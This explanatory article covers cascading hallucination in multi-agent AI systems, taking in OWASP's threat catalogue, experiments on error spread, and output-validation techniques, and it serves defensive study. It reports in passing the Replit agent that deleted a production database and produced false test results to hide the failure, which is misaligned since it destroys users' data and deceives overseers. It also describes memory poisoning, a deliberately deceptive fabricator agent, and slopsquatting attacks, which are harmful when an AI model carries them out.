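# Output validation, behavioural constraints and multi-source checking against cascading hallucination

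## What cascading hallucination is and what OWASP recommends

A cascading hallucination is a false statement that an AI agent produces and that later steps, stored memory or other agents reuse as fact. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation known for its ranked lists of software security risks, introduced the term in a catalogue of threats to AI agents first published in February 2025. OWASP recommends output validation, behavioural constraints, multi-source validation, and correction through feedback loops.

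### Models, agents and memory

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict what text is likely to come next. By predicting one fragment after another, it can answer questions, summarise documents or write code. Because likely text is not always true, a model can produce a hallucination, which is a plausible statement that is false or has no support. In the slides *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026), a co-lead of OWASP's work on agents, summarises an OpenAI paper on the causes of hallucinations as saying that an emphasis on supplying answers makes them worse.

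Some of the best-known cases involve ordinary chatbots. *LLM09:2025 誤情報 (Misinformation)*, an unofficial Japanese translation of an OWASP entry, lists an Air Canada chatbot that gave travellers wrong information, lawsuits invented by ChatGPT that caused trouble in court, and models that suggest nonexistent code libraries. A person usually reads a chatbot's answer before anything happens, but an agent's output often goes to another piece of software first.

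An agent is a language model that plans steps, calls tools and may keep memory between tasks. According to OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), the model itself decides what the application does next. It may split a goal into smaller ones, reason step by step, or use reflection, evaluating its past actions and their results before planning further. A tool call is a request to do something, such as search the web, query a database or send an email, that the model writes in a form other software can execute. The surrounding program carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

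Retrieval works in a similar way. The program fetches passages that look relevant from a document store or the web and adds them to the model's input, so the model can draw on them as well as its training. This helps with accuracy, though OWASP lists "hallucination amplification" among the risks of retrieval.

Agent memory can be short-term, lasting for a session, or persistent, kept in external storage and carried from one task to the next. Sotiropoulos sees the industry moving towards using memory to adapt agents without retraining their models, and he warns that this brings some of the risks of training into everyday operation.

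Retrieved passages, tool results, stored notes and messages from other agents all reach the model as text. A guess can therefore look exactly like a looked-up fact unless the designers attach provenance, a record of where each piece of information came from and what was derived from it.

### A pump with the wrong warranty

Suppose a manufacturer runs three sales agents that share one persistent memory. The first looks up product facts, the second writes replies to customers, and the third issues quotes. A customer asks about the warranty on a pump. The warranty is two years, but the lookup agent says it is five and saves that to memory. Nobody has attacked the system. The reply agent finds the note and promises the customer five years. A week later, the quote agent puts the same figure in a quote.

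A claim is the smallest statement in an output that someone can check on its own, such as "This pump has a five-year warranty". A reply to a customer might contain a dozen claims, eleven of them true. A checker is any program, model or person that accepts or rejects a claim or a whole output. If the pump's warranty is really two years, accepting the five-year claim is a miss, and rejecting a two-year claim is a false alarm.

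### OWASP's account of the threat

Cascading hallucination is T5 of the 17 threats in OWASP's catalogue, now in version 1.1 (December 2025). OWASP defines it as an agent generating inaccurate information that memory, tool use or exchanges with other agents then reinforce, so that the misinformation grows over several decisions. In a single agent, the reinforcement comes from reflection, self-critique or recall from memory. In multi-agent systems, it comes from message loops between agents. OWASP gives the example of a financial workflow in which one agent mistakes an anomalous transaction for a legitimate one, and later agents validate the mistake and act on it.

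Early in the document, OWASP describes self-critique as a way for an agent to identify and correct its errors, but under T5 it appears as a way for errors to take hold. Either can happen, depending largely on whether the critique draws on anything the original answer did not. If the lookup agent checks whether five years is right by consulting only its own note, it will probably conclude that the figure is correct.

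The definition covers honest mistakes, but the name of T5 in full is "Cascading Hallucination Attacks", and all four of its scenarios begin with an attacker:

- An attacker slips false product details into a sales agent's responses. They accumulate in long-term memory and logs, and the misinformation gets worse in later conversations.
- An attacker puts invented API endpoints (addresses at which one program accepts requests from another) into an agent's context. The agent then generates calls to them and leaks data.
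- An attacker implants a false treatment guideline in a medical agent's responses. Further hallucinations build on it until the recommendations endanger patients.
- An attacker injects false exchange rates, and agents negotiate currency transactions at unrealistic values and lose money.

These may not all be hallucinations. In the currency scenario, the agents could reason correctly from a false number that somebody gave them, without any model inventing anything. The sales scenario closely resembles one that OWASP lists under a different threat, memory poisoning (T1). In that scenario, an attacker corrupts the refund policies in a memory that several customer-service agents share.

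Elsewhere in the document, OWASP gives an accidental example that mentions no attacker. In a hypothetical smart home, a security agent hallucinates a threshold and tells other devices that failed access attempts are low risk. Researchers outside security also study the problem without assuming an attacker. *Failure Modes in Agentic AI*, a workshop description from the machine-learning conference ICML, lists error cascades and unstable memory among the failures that tests of a single exchange often miss.

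In a real incident that OWASP files under a different threat, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database. OWASP lists the case in its threat catalogue as a supply-chain scenario and writes that the agent hallucinated a fake database, deleted the real one and produced false test results to hide the failure. Sotiropoulos uses the case to illustrate rogue agents and writes that the agent hallucinated a maintenance task. In both accounts, something the model made up led to a destructive action, with no outsider involved.

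The choice of defence depends partly on whether a false statement is an accident or an attack. Authentication and access control can keep an outsider from writing to the pump maker's memory, but they don't stop the lookup agent from writing an error there, because it is authorised to write. An attacker can also study a checker and word a false statement to get past it, which doesn't happen with an accidental error. Once the statement is in memory, the reply and quote agents read the same words whoever wrote them.

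### T5 among OWASP's other lists

OWASP maintains two ranked lists that overlap with T5. One of them, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, has 2026 in its title, but OWASP (2025) dates it December 9, 2025 on its download page. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers in the press release for the list. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario describe version 1.1 of the threat catalogue as a minor update to align it with this list.

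None of the ten entries is called cascading hallucination. The closest are ASI06, on memory and context poisoning, and ASI08, on cascading failures. Sotiropoulos describes ASI06 as adversaries planting false knowledge in an agent's memory, retrieval store or context, and ASI08 as "a single fault or malicious event" spreading across linked agents. His example for ASI08 nearly fits T5 as well. In it, a detection agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, because of a hallucination or an injected alert, and the downstream defence agents respond by shutting down parts of the network. Adversa AI, a security vendor, quotes OWASP as saying that ASI08 concerns the spread of faults "rather than their origin", and links the entry to T5. The trade outlet SC Media reports that OWASP describes the result as an initial defect amplified into system-wide impact.

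On these wordings, the warranty error belongs under ASI08. It would belong under ASI06 only if somebody had planted it. The boundary is blurry, however, because Sotiropoulos explains how ASI08 works in almost the same sentences he uses for ASI06, and both explanations include attackers.

The older list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, covers large language models (LLMs) in general. OWASP presents T5 as an extension of that list's 2025 entry on misinformation, which Sotiropoulos summarises as false but credible outputs that mislead users. T5 adds cases where the agent itself or another agent is misled. OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the Top 10 on August 3, 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists misinformation seventh, up from ninth in 2025, and excessive agency, the risk that a system has more power to act than it should, third.

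OWASP (2026) says in its September announcement that the new edition draws on thousands of real incidents. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, says there that the team tested expert opinion against those incidents to decide which risks to prioritise. Expert opinion still counts for a good deal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that prompt injection, in which outside text tricks a model into following an attacker's instructions, kept first place despite relatively few recorded incidents. Wilson also wants security to start from the assumption that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled", with enforceable controls on what it can access, decide and do. This is similar in spirit to the second of the four defences under T5. However, the incident data help rank the risks, and the announcement gives no figures on how well any defence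 works.

### The recommended measures

OWASP covers the four defences under T5 in one 19-word sentence and defines none of them. Some brevity is fair in a summary table, but the rest of the document adds little about what the terms mean, so the working definitions below are not OWASP's.

Output validation means checking what a model produced before anything else uses it. OWASP asks for "robust" mechanisms but does not specify what they should check the output against. For a separate threat, the manipulation of users, it suggests filtering manipulated responses with guardrails, moderation services or another model. A moderation service that screens for abuse would probably not block a polite but false sentence about a five-year warranty.

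A behavioural constraint limits what an agent may say, store or do, regardless of the model's output. For example, the pump maker could allow the quote agent to issue only warranty terms that come straight from the product database. OWASP uses the phrase in one other place, in a set of steps against the manipulation of an agent's reasoning. There, the constraints should prevent "self-reinforcement loops" and stop agents from adjusting their own objectives. OWASP does not list T5 among the threats those steps address. A limit on objectives would not help with the pump either, because the lookup agent had a fact wrong but its objective never changed.

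Multi-source validation, or multi-source checking, means accepting a claim only if several models or outside sources support it. OWASP doesn't specify how many are needed or what counts as a separate source. These details matter because agents can agree without providing independent evidence. If asked about the pump, the reply agent and the quote agent will both answer five years, but they have read the same note, so their agreement is worth no more than the note.

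Feedback loops, in which detected errors lead to corrections in the system, are the vaguest item. OWASP does not specify who or what supplies the feedback, or how far a correction should reach. Fixing only the note in memory would leave the customer with the wrong email and the wrong quote. OWASP also lists reflection, which is itself a feedback loop, among the ways a hallucination grows.

OWASP adds to these four a requirement that AI-generated knowledge undergo secondary validation before anyone uses it in critical decisions. It acknowledges that this validation will face the same scaling limits as human oversight and would need similar remedies. OWASP describes those limits under threat T10, "Overwhelming Human in the Loop". Agents can produce decisions faster than people can review them, and overloaded reviewers approve things in a hurry. For this threat, OWASP recommends adjusting the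 amount of human oversight to risk, confidence and context, automating low-risk decisions and reserving human attention for high-risk anomalies.

That remedy has a weakness when applied to false statements, because somebody has to judge the risk of a claim before knowing whether it is true. A warranty period in a routine email looks low-risk. If secondary validation begins only when the quote agent prepares a binding offer, the five-year claim has already been in memory for a week and reached a customer. OWASP does not define "critical", so it is unclear whether the email should have triggered a check. In its separate playbook on memory, OWASP is more concrete and recommends checks before an agent stores anything that will persist across sessions.

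OWASP also sets no acceptable rate of misses or false alarms for T5, even though a stricter checker usually lets fewer false claims through but blocks more true ones. The word "robust" is the only part of T5 that would suggest a checker is inadequate if it missed half of all false claims. OWASP also cites no experiment in which any of the four measures, alone or together, reduced cascading hallucinations.

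## How a false statement spreads and where it can be stopped

A false claim, such as that a pump has a five-year warranty, can spread into later sentences of the same answer, the agent's next step, shared memory, or a message to another agent. Designers can add a check before the system reuses, stores, passes on or acts on the claim. The value of each check depends partly on whether later agents repair errors or build on them, and experiments have found both.

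### Four routes and four places to check

As a language model writes an answer, the text it has already written becomes part of its input. Once the lookup agent has written "five-year warranty", a sentence such as "We will therefore repair a failure in year four free of charge" fits better than a correction would. This adds a second false claim, which the model might never have made without the first. A check before reuse would have to interrupt the answer halfway through. It is usually easier to check the finished draft, and waiting does little harm because nobody has read it yet. But the checker then has to find both false claims, and if it rejects only the promise about year four, the five-year claim stays in.

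An agent's result at one step usually goes into the input for the next. Suppose a customer bought the pump in 2024, and the lookup agent works out when the warranty ends using a length of five years instead of the correct two. It gets 2029 instead of 2026. The addition is correct, so a checker that looks only at the calculation will accept the date. A check before the calculation only has to compare the warranty length with the product database. A later check has to trace the date back to the warranty length, and the agent must then redo everything it did in between.

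Saving the claim to shared memory keeps it available after the task ends. An admission check, a test that a statement must pass before it enters memory, would stop the error before the reply agent or the quote agent could read it. Once the claim is stored, somebody has to find every reply, quote and further note that agents derived from it. Without provenance, that means searching everything the agents have written since.

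The lookup agent could also send the figure straight to the reply agent. This bypasses the admission check because nothing enters memory, so the system also needs a check on outgoing messages. Once the message arrives, both agents have the wrong figure, and the reply agent probably has less information about its source than the lookup agent did. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes cascades to agents treating each other's output as premises, to repetition, and to the storage and reuse of unverified claims.

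The last chance to stop a false statement comes just before an action, such as sending the email. All four routes lead here, so one check can catch an error however it arrived. The check also covers fewer claims. If the lookup agent saves a hundred product facts and the other agents use five of them, an admission check tests a hundred statements and a check before action tests five. But a miss at this point is hard to undo, because software can't unsend an email and the manufacturer may have to honour the quote. Even when the check works, the false note stays in memory, where a later task could use it.

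### Two simple calculations

Suppose an agent takes ten steps, and each step has a 2% chance of adding an error that nobody corrects. The chance that all ten steps are free of such errors is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 0.817, so 18.3% of runs end with at least one error. With fifty steps, the share rises to 63.6%. If a checker caught half the errors at every step, the ten-step share would drop to 9.6%.

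This treats the steps as independent, but there is evidence that errors cluster. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) compares how often an unsupported claim follows another unsupported claim with how often it follows a supported one. The ratio grew with model size, from 1.28 to 2.85. This may be partly because a model that knows little about a topic gets many things wrong in a row, without one error causing the next. Among answers that contained both kinds of claim, the ratio was smaller but still above 1, at 1.08 to 1.71. Even this may overstate the causal effect, because neighbouring sentences often deal with the same detail, and a model might know an inventor's career well and her childhood badly.

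If 2% is the error rate after a clean step, clustering doesn't change the 18.3% of runs with at least one error, because that share depends only on whether a first error happens. But the runs that go wrong contain more errors on average. With a ratio of 2.85, the chance of an error rises from 2% after a clean step to 5.7% straight after another error.

Nothing in this calculation lets a later step repair an earlier mistake. For agents that revise each other's work, a different formula may suit better. Let h_i be an error score between 0 and 1 for the text after agent i. If each agent passes on a share α of the previous score and adds an amount δ of its own, then:

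h_i = αh_(i-1) + δ

With α = 0.6, δ = 0.05 and a starting score of 0.4, the second agent lowers the score to 0.29 and the third to 0.224. The score keeps falling towards δ/(1 − α), or 0.125, where each agent adds as much error as it removes, so longer chains of the same agents can't bring it below that level. These agents can also make a good answer worse. If the first agent scores 0.05, the next two raise the score to 0.08 and then 0.098. With α = 0.9 and the same δ, the limit is 0.5, so a score of 0.4 would rise.

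The ten-step calculation fits work in which each step builds on the one before and nobody revisits earlier steps, such as a series of tool calls. The α formula fits repeated rewriting of one text. The most important factor is whether a later agent can notice the mistake. The reply agent might correct the warranty if it can check the product database, but if it has only the lookup agent's note, it will pass on the whole error, and α for that claim will be close to 1 however many agents join the chain.

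The two calculations also measure different things. If a manufacturer issues one wrong quote, the run has failed, even if the average error score across all the manufacturer's documents is low.

### An experiment in which errors shrank

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) studied chains of agents that rewrite each other's answers. They ran 500 chains on ten topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines, the Roman Empire and black holes. Half the chains had two agents and half had three, which gave 1,250 answers to score. The agents used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. Each agent after the first received the original question and all the earlier answers.

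To score an answer, the researchers split it into claims and measured how closely each claim resembled an entry in a list of reference facts. A language model also judged every claim. The method combined the two results into a hallucination score between 0 and 1, where lower is better, relying more on the judge where the reference facts gave weak support. The researchers reported factual accuracy separately, as agreement with the reference facts. The two scores can add up to more than 1, as they did for the first agents in the three-agent chains, which scored 0.422 for hallucination and 0.789 for accuracy. A hallucination score of 0.422 therefore doesn't mean that 42% of the claims were false.

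By the third agent, the hallucination score was down to 0.272, but factual accuracy had also dropped, to 0.769. In the two-agent chains, the hallucination score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 and accuracy from 0.795 to 0.790. So the extra agent lowered the hallucination score further but also lost some true content.

Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected or weakened the claim in 54.6% of transitions, left a hallucination in place in 21.3% and amplified it in 7.3%. Another 15.2% were deletions or overcorrections, in which an agent distorted or needlessly removed something true. In the remaining 1.6%, the claim changed into a different one. No category covers true claims that stayed true, so these percentages can't show how much accurate material was lost.

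The chain was less factually accurate (0.769) than two simpler methods, a single agent (0.792) and an agent with retrieval (0.798). (The paper gives the retrieval method 0.815 in a second table, without explaining the difference.) The chain still had the lowest hallucination score. Jamshidi and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and recommend retrieval where factual completeness matters. For the pump maker, this would be a strong argument for giving one agent access to the product database before adding two more agents to revise its answers.

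Another problem with the main result is that GPT-5.3 apparently always went first and LLaMA always went third. GPT-5.3's average hallucination score over all its answers was 0.417564, which is exactly the mean of the first agents' averages in the two-agent chains (0.412643) and the three-agent chains (0.422485). LLaMA's average, 0.272413, matches the third agents' score to all six digits. These matches would be very unlikely if the order had varied. If the order was fixed, the fall from 0.422 to 0.272 could come from revision, from LLaMA being better on this measure, or from both, and the main runs can't separate them.

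A smaller analysis does vary the order:

| Order of the three models | Final hallucination score | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3, LLaMA | 0.263 | 0.772 |
| DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5.3, LLaMA | 0.271 | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.3, LLaMA, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286 | 0.776 |
| LLaMA, GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.304 | 0.781 |
| LLaMA, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5.3 | 0.326 | 0.789 |
| DeepSeek-V3, LLaMA, GPT-5.3 | 0.338 | 0.791 |

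The final score depends heavily on which model goes last. The gap between the best and worst order is 0.075, half the size of the fall in the main three-agent runs. Every order ends below the single-agent score of about 0.417, which is some evidence that revision helps. But that score is almost identical to GPT-5.3's average, so the single agent was probably GPT-5.3, which makes it the wrong baseline for a chain that starts with LLaMA. Jamshidi and colleagues don't give first-agent scores for the six orders, but they comment that later rewriting increased hallucination when LLaMA went first and DeepSeek-V3 last.

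The table also shows accuracy rising almost in step with the hallucination score. LLaMA may write more cautiously, making fewer unsupported claims but also fewer true ones. The scoring method may also contribute. In the published algorithm, the agents never see their scores, so removing parts of the scoring method shouldn't change what they write. Yet when the researchers removed parts one at a time, the hallucination score rose from 0.272 to between 0.301 and 0.338, and reported accuracy fell. So some of these differences probably come from the measurement.

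The paper includes the α formula but doesn't estimate α or δ, and a constant α doesn't fit the averages. If DeepSeek-V3 was always second, its overall average implies a score of 0.352 for the middle agent in the three-agent chains. In that case, the score fell by 0.071 at the first handover and by 0.079 at the second. With α below 1, the formula requires each fall to be smaller than the one before. Using a different model at each position would easily explain the mismatch.

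For a case like the pump, the most relevant experiment would be to insert a known false claim at the start and measure how far it spreads. Jamshidi and colleagues describe such tests in their design, along with tests on chains of five and seven agents, but publish no results from either.

### Experiments in which errors took hold

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that a model builds on its own errors in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4, asking whether a number was prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then justified that answer. GPT-4, for example, denied that 9677 is prime and wrongly explained that it equals 13 × 745.

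The researchers then asked each model about its false justifications in a new session. ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false claims as false, and GPT-4 identified 87%. GPT-4 therefore usually had enough knowledge to reject the supporting claim, but had made it to justify an answer it had already given, which the researchers call snowballing.

The questions were deliberately hard for these models, which had to commit to an answer before doing any working. Asking them to reason step by step eliminated errors on the senator questions and reduced them to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. However, about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim, because an early mistake in the reasoning now had the same effect as an initial wrong "Yes" or "No". Both models are old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models, but the mechanism is more general.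 *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes it to association, in which a false premise or a repeated wrong answer in the input strengthens the model's link to the false continuation.

Stuff (2026) tests whether a person can produce the same effect. In the experiment, a model generated true and false statements about a film or book, judged them in a separate session, and then responded to a user who asserted the false ones. Models sometimes accepted statements they had already identified as false.

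Plain repetition is a milder form of pressure. *Fallibility, Persuadability, and Correctability of Large Language Models Under Sustained Conversational Misinformation Pressure* (Rodriguez, Hansen and colleagues, University of Arizona, *Scientific Reports*, 2026) tested seven models on 100 false statements, such as "a square has five sides", repeating each up to 50 times in one conversation. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the 100 at first, but accepted 18 after 50 repetitions, according to the Financial Express. In 34 of the 100 conversations, it switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same statement. A checker that asks such a model only once, in the middle of the conversation, may get either answer.

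The other models did much better. Digital Trends reports that GPT-3.5 affirmed a false statement in 12.3% of its responses, GPT-4o in less than 1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0.08%. If every statement was tested 50 times, 0.08% is four responses out of 5,000. Inc. Russia reports that the less clear-cut statements made up 18% of the total but 23.4% of the affirmations. It also reports the researchers' warning that the tested versions may be out of date.

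Arguing with the models had mixed effects. When the researchers switched from repetition to increasingly hostile objections, GPT-3.5's rate fell to 2.6%, while DeepSeek-R1's rose from 1% to 22.2%. Some of that rise may not be real agreement, because DeepSeek-R1 often gave sarcastic replies that were hard to classify. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o answered only 27.32% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, under sustained misleading persuasion. GPT-4o almost never gave way in the Arizona study, but exam questions are much harder than asking how many sides a square has, and it would get some of them wrong even without the persuasion.

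The Arizona researchers also showed the models their own mistakes in new conversations. Four models, including GPT-4o, corrected all of them, but GPT-3.5 corrected only 32%. Together with the results on snowballing, this suggests that a check before reuse should present the claim without the conversation that produced it. That only helps if the checker has other information about the claim, so a new session of the same model could check how many sides a square has but not the warranty on this pump.

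### False beliefs in groups of agents

When several agents exchange messages, an error can spread through the whole group and persist. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) defines false consensus as occurring when the average probability that agents adopt a false statement rises above a set threshold and stays there for a set number of rounds, so a brief rise doesn't count.

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of six agents, only one of which, called the fabricator, was instructed to promote a false claim. In each of ten rounds, every agent searched a simulated web, read messages from its neighbours, consulted its own memory, and decided whether to accept the claim, reject it or remain uncertain. Any agent that accepted the claim then published an article supporting it, which the others could find in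 the next round.

The researchers tested ten models on 540 invented claims. Asked directly, without messages, memory or search, the models accepted between 0% and 9.1% of the claims. After ten rounds, acceptance ranged from 33.7% to 96.0%, depending on the model and on who could message whom. Averaged over three communication networks, acceptance reached 35.1% for Claude Sonnet 5, 50.4% for GPT-5.5 and 94.5% for Qwen3-32B, which had accepted none of the claims at the start. Larger models weren't consistently more resistant. The shape of the network affected how quickly acceptance rose, but for most models it made little difference to the final level.

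These numbers are striking for recent models, but the setting made the claims hard to resist. Each claim concerned something that doesn't exist, such as a new product, and the researchers had made sure that none of the original web pages mentioned it. An agent searching for evidence would therefore find articles supporting the claim and none contradicting it. The fabricator also never gave up. Still, Qwen models accepted 82.4% of claims that the researchers classed as impossible, so missing counter-evidence can't be the whole explanation.

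A false belief can also affect decisions. 机器之心's *AI也会「以讹传讹」？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, reports that the researchers asked the five ordinary agents for three recommendations after the exchanges ended. The nonexistent item appeared in 13.1% to 75.8% of the lists, depending on the model and on whether the agent could search again. Searching again, on a web that still contained the false articles, lowered Qwen3-32B's figure only from 75.8% to 72.6%.

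Stopping the fabricator halfway through barely changed acceptance, since the articles and memories remained. Yu and colleagues then compared several defences in a setting where 84.4% of agents otherwise accepted the claim. A reminder to think independently, present from the start, reduced this to 79.7%, and labelling the original pages as official reduced it to 83.4%. After the claim had spread, adding articles that refuted it reduced acceptance to 57.1%. A correction sent to every agent at that stage still left 27.8% accepting the claim. These results don't show that checking late is better than checking early, because neither early measure tested the claim itself, and the experiment did not include an admission check that compares a statement with a reliable record.

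Nobody fabricated the pump error. Yu and colleagues describe a closer case, a study by Becker and colleagues (2026) in which no agent was trying to deceive the others. Agents exposed to misinformation could still retain it and pass it on, and the results depended on the group's make-up and how it reached decisions.

### Why the results differ

Jamshidi and colleagues asked about subjects that are well covered in language models' training, so an agent that reads a wrong sentence about photosynthesis has learned a great deal that contradicts it. Yu and colleagues used invented entities, so an agent's only specific information came from the fabricator and from agents that had already accepted its claims. Even among the ten topics in the rewriting experiment, hallucination scores ranged from 0.265 for photosynthesis to 0.487 for black holes.

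The agents also had different jobs. An agent revising an answer can drop a doubtful sentence and still produce a good text, which may be how some of the errors disappeared. An agent that must accept or reject a single claim has to address it, although it can remain uncertain. No agent in the rewriting chains argued for an error after a later agent had removed it, whereas the fabricator returned every round.

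Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Jamshidi and colleagues averaged over all the claims in an answer, whereas Yu and colleagues followed one claim at a time. A chain can improve on average while one false statement passes through unchanged, as 21.3% of transitions in the rewriting experiment show.

As with the invented products, no model learned the pump's warranty in training, and this is probably the most important similarity between the cases. Nothing the reply agent learned contradicts a note giving the warranty as five years. The claim can spread without anyone pushing it, because the reply agent doesn't test it. A check has to compare the note with the product database, and there is least to correct if this happens before the lookup agent saves the note.

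## Checking an output's format, references and calculations

Ordinary code should compare a note with the product database, and it can make several other checks without relying on a language model's judgment. It returns the same result for the same output every time, and confident wording does not affect that result. But code tests only what a programmer specified, so it is important to know exactly what passing a check proves.

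| Check, in running order | What a pass proves | The five-year warranty |
|---|---|---|
| Structure and types | The required fields are there and hold the right kind of value | Passes |
| Allowed values and ranges | The designer permitted each value | Passes |
| Existence | The registry had an entry under this name or number at the time of the lookup | Passes, because the pump's product number is real |
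| Agreement with a record | The value matches the one on file for this item | Fails, because the record has 2 |
| Recalculation | The result follows from these inputs by this formula | An expiry date of 2024 + 5 = 2029 passes |
| Tests on code | The code gave the expected results on the inputs tested | Doesn't apply |

The checks that take little compute come first, and later ones often depend on them. Code can't look up a product number that is missing, and it shouldn't run a program before checking the packages the program installs.

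Suppose the lookup agent has to answer in JSON, a text format with named fields, and writes `{"warranty_years": 5}`. The schema, a machine-readable description of the permitted form, requires a field called `warranty_years` containing a whole number, so the answer passes. The manufacturer's longest warranty on any product is ten years, so the answer also passes a range check of 0 to 10. It fails only when the program fetches the pump's record and finds a warranty of two years.

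A tighter range would help a little. If pumps only come with one-, two- or three-year warranties, a list of those values would reject 5 but still accept 3. The program should also take the product number from the customer's order, because if the agent supplied it, the agent could give the number of a different pump that has a five-year warranty, and the lookup would pass.

### Structure, types and ranges

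Code can check a finished output against a schema or enforce the schema while the model is writing. The second method is called constrained decoding. The model writes one token (a short fragment of text) at a time, and at each step software blocks every token that couldn't continue a valid output. If the schema requires a number after `"warranty_years":`, the model can't write "five", but it can still write the wrong number.

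Constrained decoding doesn't always guarantee a valid result. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested six constrained-decoding systems on about 10,000 real schemas. The best system supported twice as many schemas as the worst, and some systems accepted a schema and then failed to produce output that complied with it. The commercial systems supported fewer features but were reliable on the schemas they accepted. Running an ordinary validator on the finished output takes very little compute and catches the failures.

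Output that matches its schema often contains wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a schema, a question and a text containing the answer. Averaged over three kinds of source, GPT-5.4 scored 99.3% for matching the schema but 79.8% for exact values. The best score for exact values was 83.0% on ordinary text and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. The scoring was strict, so "United States" counted as wrong if the expected answer was "American", and so did a correct value in the wrong place in a list. Some of the errors are therefore harmless, but a schema check can't separate them from the serious ones.

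### Does a required format make answers worse?

If a format check lowered answer quality, it could cause some of the errors that later checks have to find. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) found that strict formats could hinder reasoning but improve classification. However, Geng and colleagues report that constrained decoding improved results by up to 4%, even on school mathematics.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) reports 144 comparisons on six open-weight models. Requiring a format made a statistically significant difference in 76 of them, and lowered scores in 72 of those. The instruction to use a format caused most of the drop, lowering scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for constrained decoding. On three recent closed models, the instruction alone lowered scores little or not at all.

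One of the three was Claude Haiku 4.5, which gained 1.1 points on mathematics when asked for JSON. In *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), however, the same model's score fell from 88.7% to 52.5% on hard mathematics problems. Fan's instruction was 1,774 characters long and required separate fields for the known values, the approach and the verification of each step, and many of Haiku's answers hit the length limit before they were finished. The limit can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even when the limit was four times as high.

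Fan argues that a format does harm when a model has little spare capacity for the task. But Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored almost the same without the format, and only Haiku got worse with it, so it is hard to know in advance which models have spare capacity. The most worrying result for agents was that GPT-4o-mini, when forced to answer through a tool call, wrote no reasoning first and was 10% accurate, compared with 60% in free text.

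Lee and colleagues and Fan both recommend letting the model reason in plain text and converting the answer afterwards. In Fan's tests, this recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. The checks then have to run on the converted version, because the conversion can introduce errors, as it occasionally did for a small Llama model in *Let Me Speak Freely?*. Copying a warranty period from a record takes hardly any reasoning, so the format probably has little effect on the lookup agent's answers. The risk is greater for an agent that works out a complicated quote.

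### Invented software packages

An existence check looks up a name in an authoritative list. For an API endpoint, that list should be the API's published specification. A trial request is a bad substitute because, in OWASP's scenario of invented endpoints, the request itself leaks the data.

Researchers have measured the problem most thoroughly for software packages, ready-made code that programmers install by name from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 code samples. The models named 2.23 million packages, 19.7% of which didn't exist. Commercial models averaged 5.2% and open-source models 21.7%.

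The researchers then reran 500 prompts that had led to an invented package, ten more times each. The same invented name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. An attacker can register a malicious package under one of the recurring names and wait for a model to recommend it, an attack known as slopsquatting.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.63% and 5.02% of package mentions were invented, and the one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer an outlier. The comparison with 2024 is approximate because Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models which packages were needed, whereas Churilov extracted the names from the code. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so a malicious package under one of those names could reach users of all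 five.

Other models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models. The very small Qwen-1.5b invented nearly half of the packages it named. Retrieval reduced the average to 11.5%, so a checker would still have many invented packages to catch.

Existence checks also raise false alarms. Python code often imports a package under a different name from the one used to install it. For instance, `scikit-image` is imported as `skimage`. Churilov at first counted such imports as invented packages, and correcting this and other mistakes lowered every model's rate of invented packages by about a fifth. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, counting modules that come with Python as invented would have raised the average rate from 24.7% to 32.3%.

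### Invented court cases

*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database, lists court decisions about filings with hallucinated material, usually fake citations. According to the legal data company Vaquill, it listed 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. Charlotin normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, but some entries involve only alleged use of AI.

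The true number of affected filings must be higher. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) notes that many hallucinations probably go unnoticed, that judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts and never reach the searchable databases. The trend is less clear. Keckley's *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the number of cases worldwide fell in the second and third quarters of 2026.

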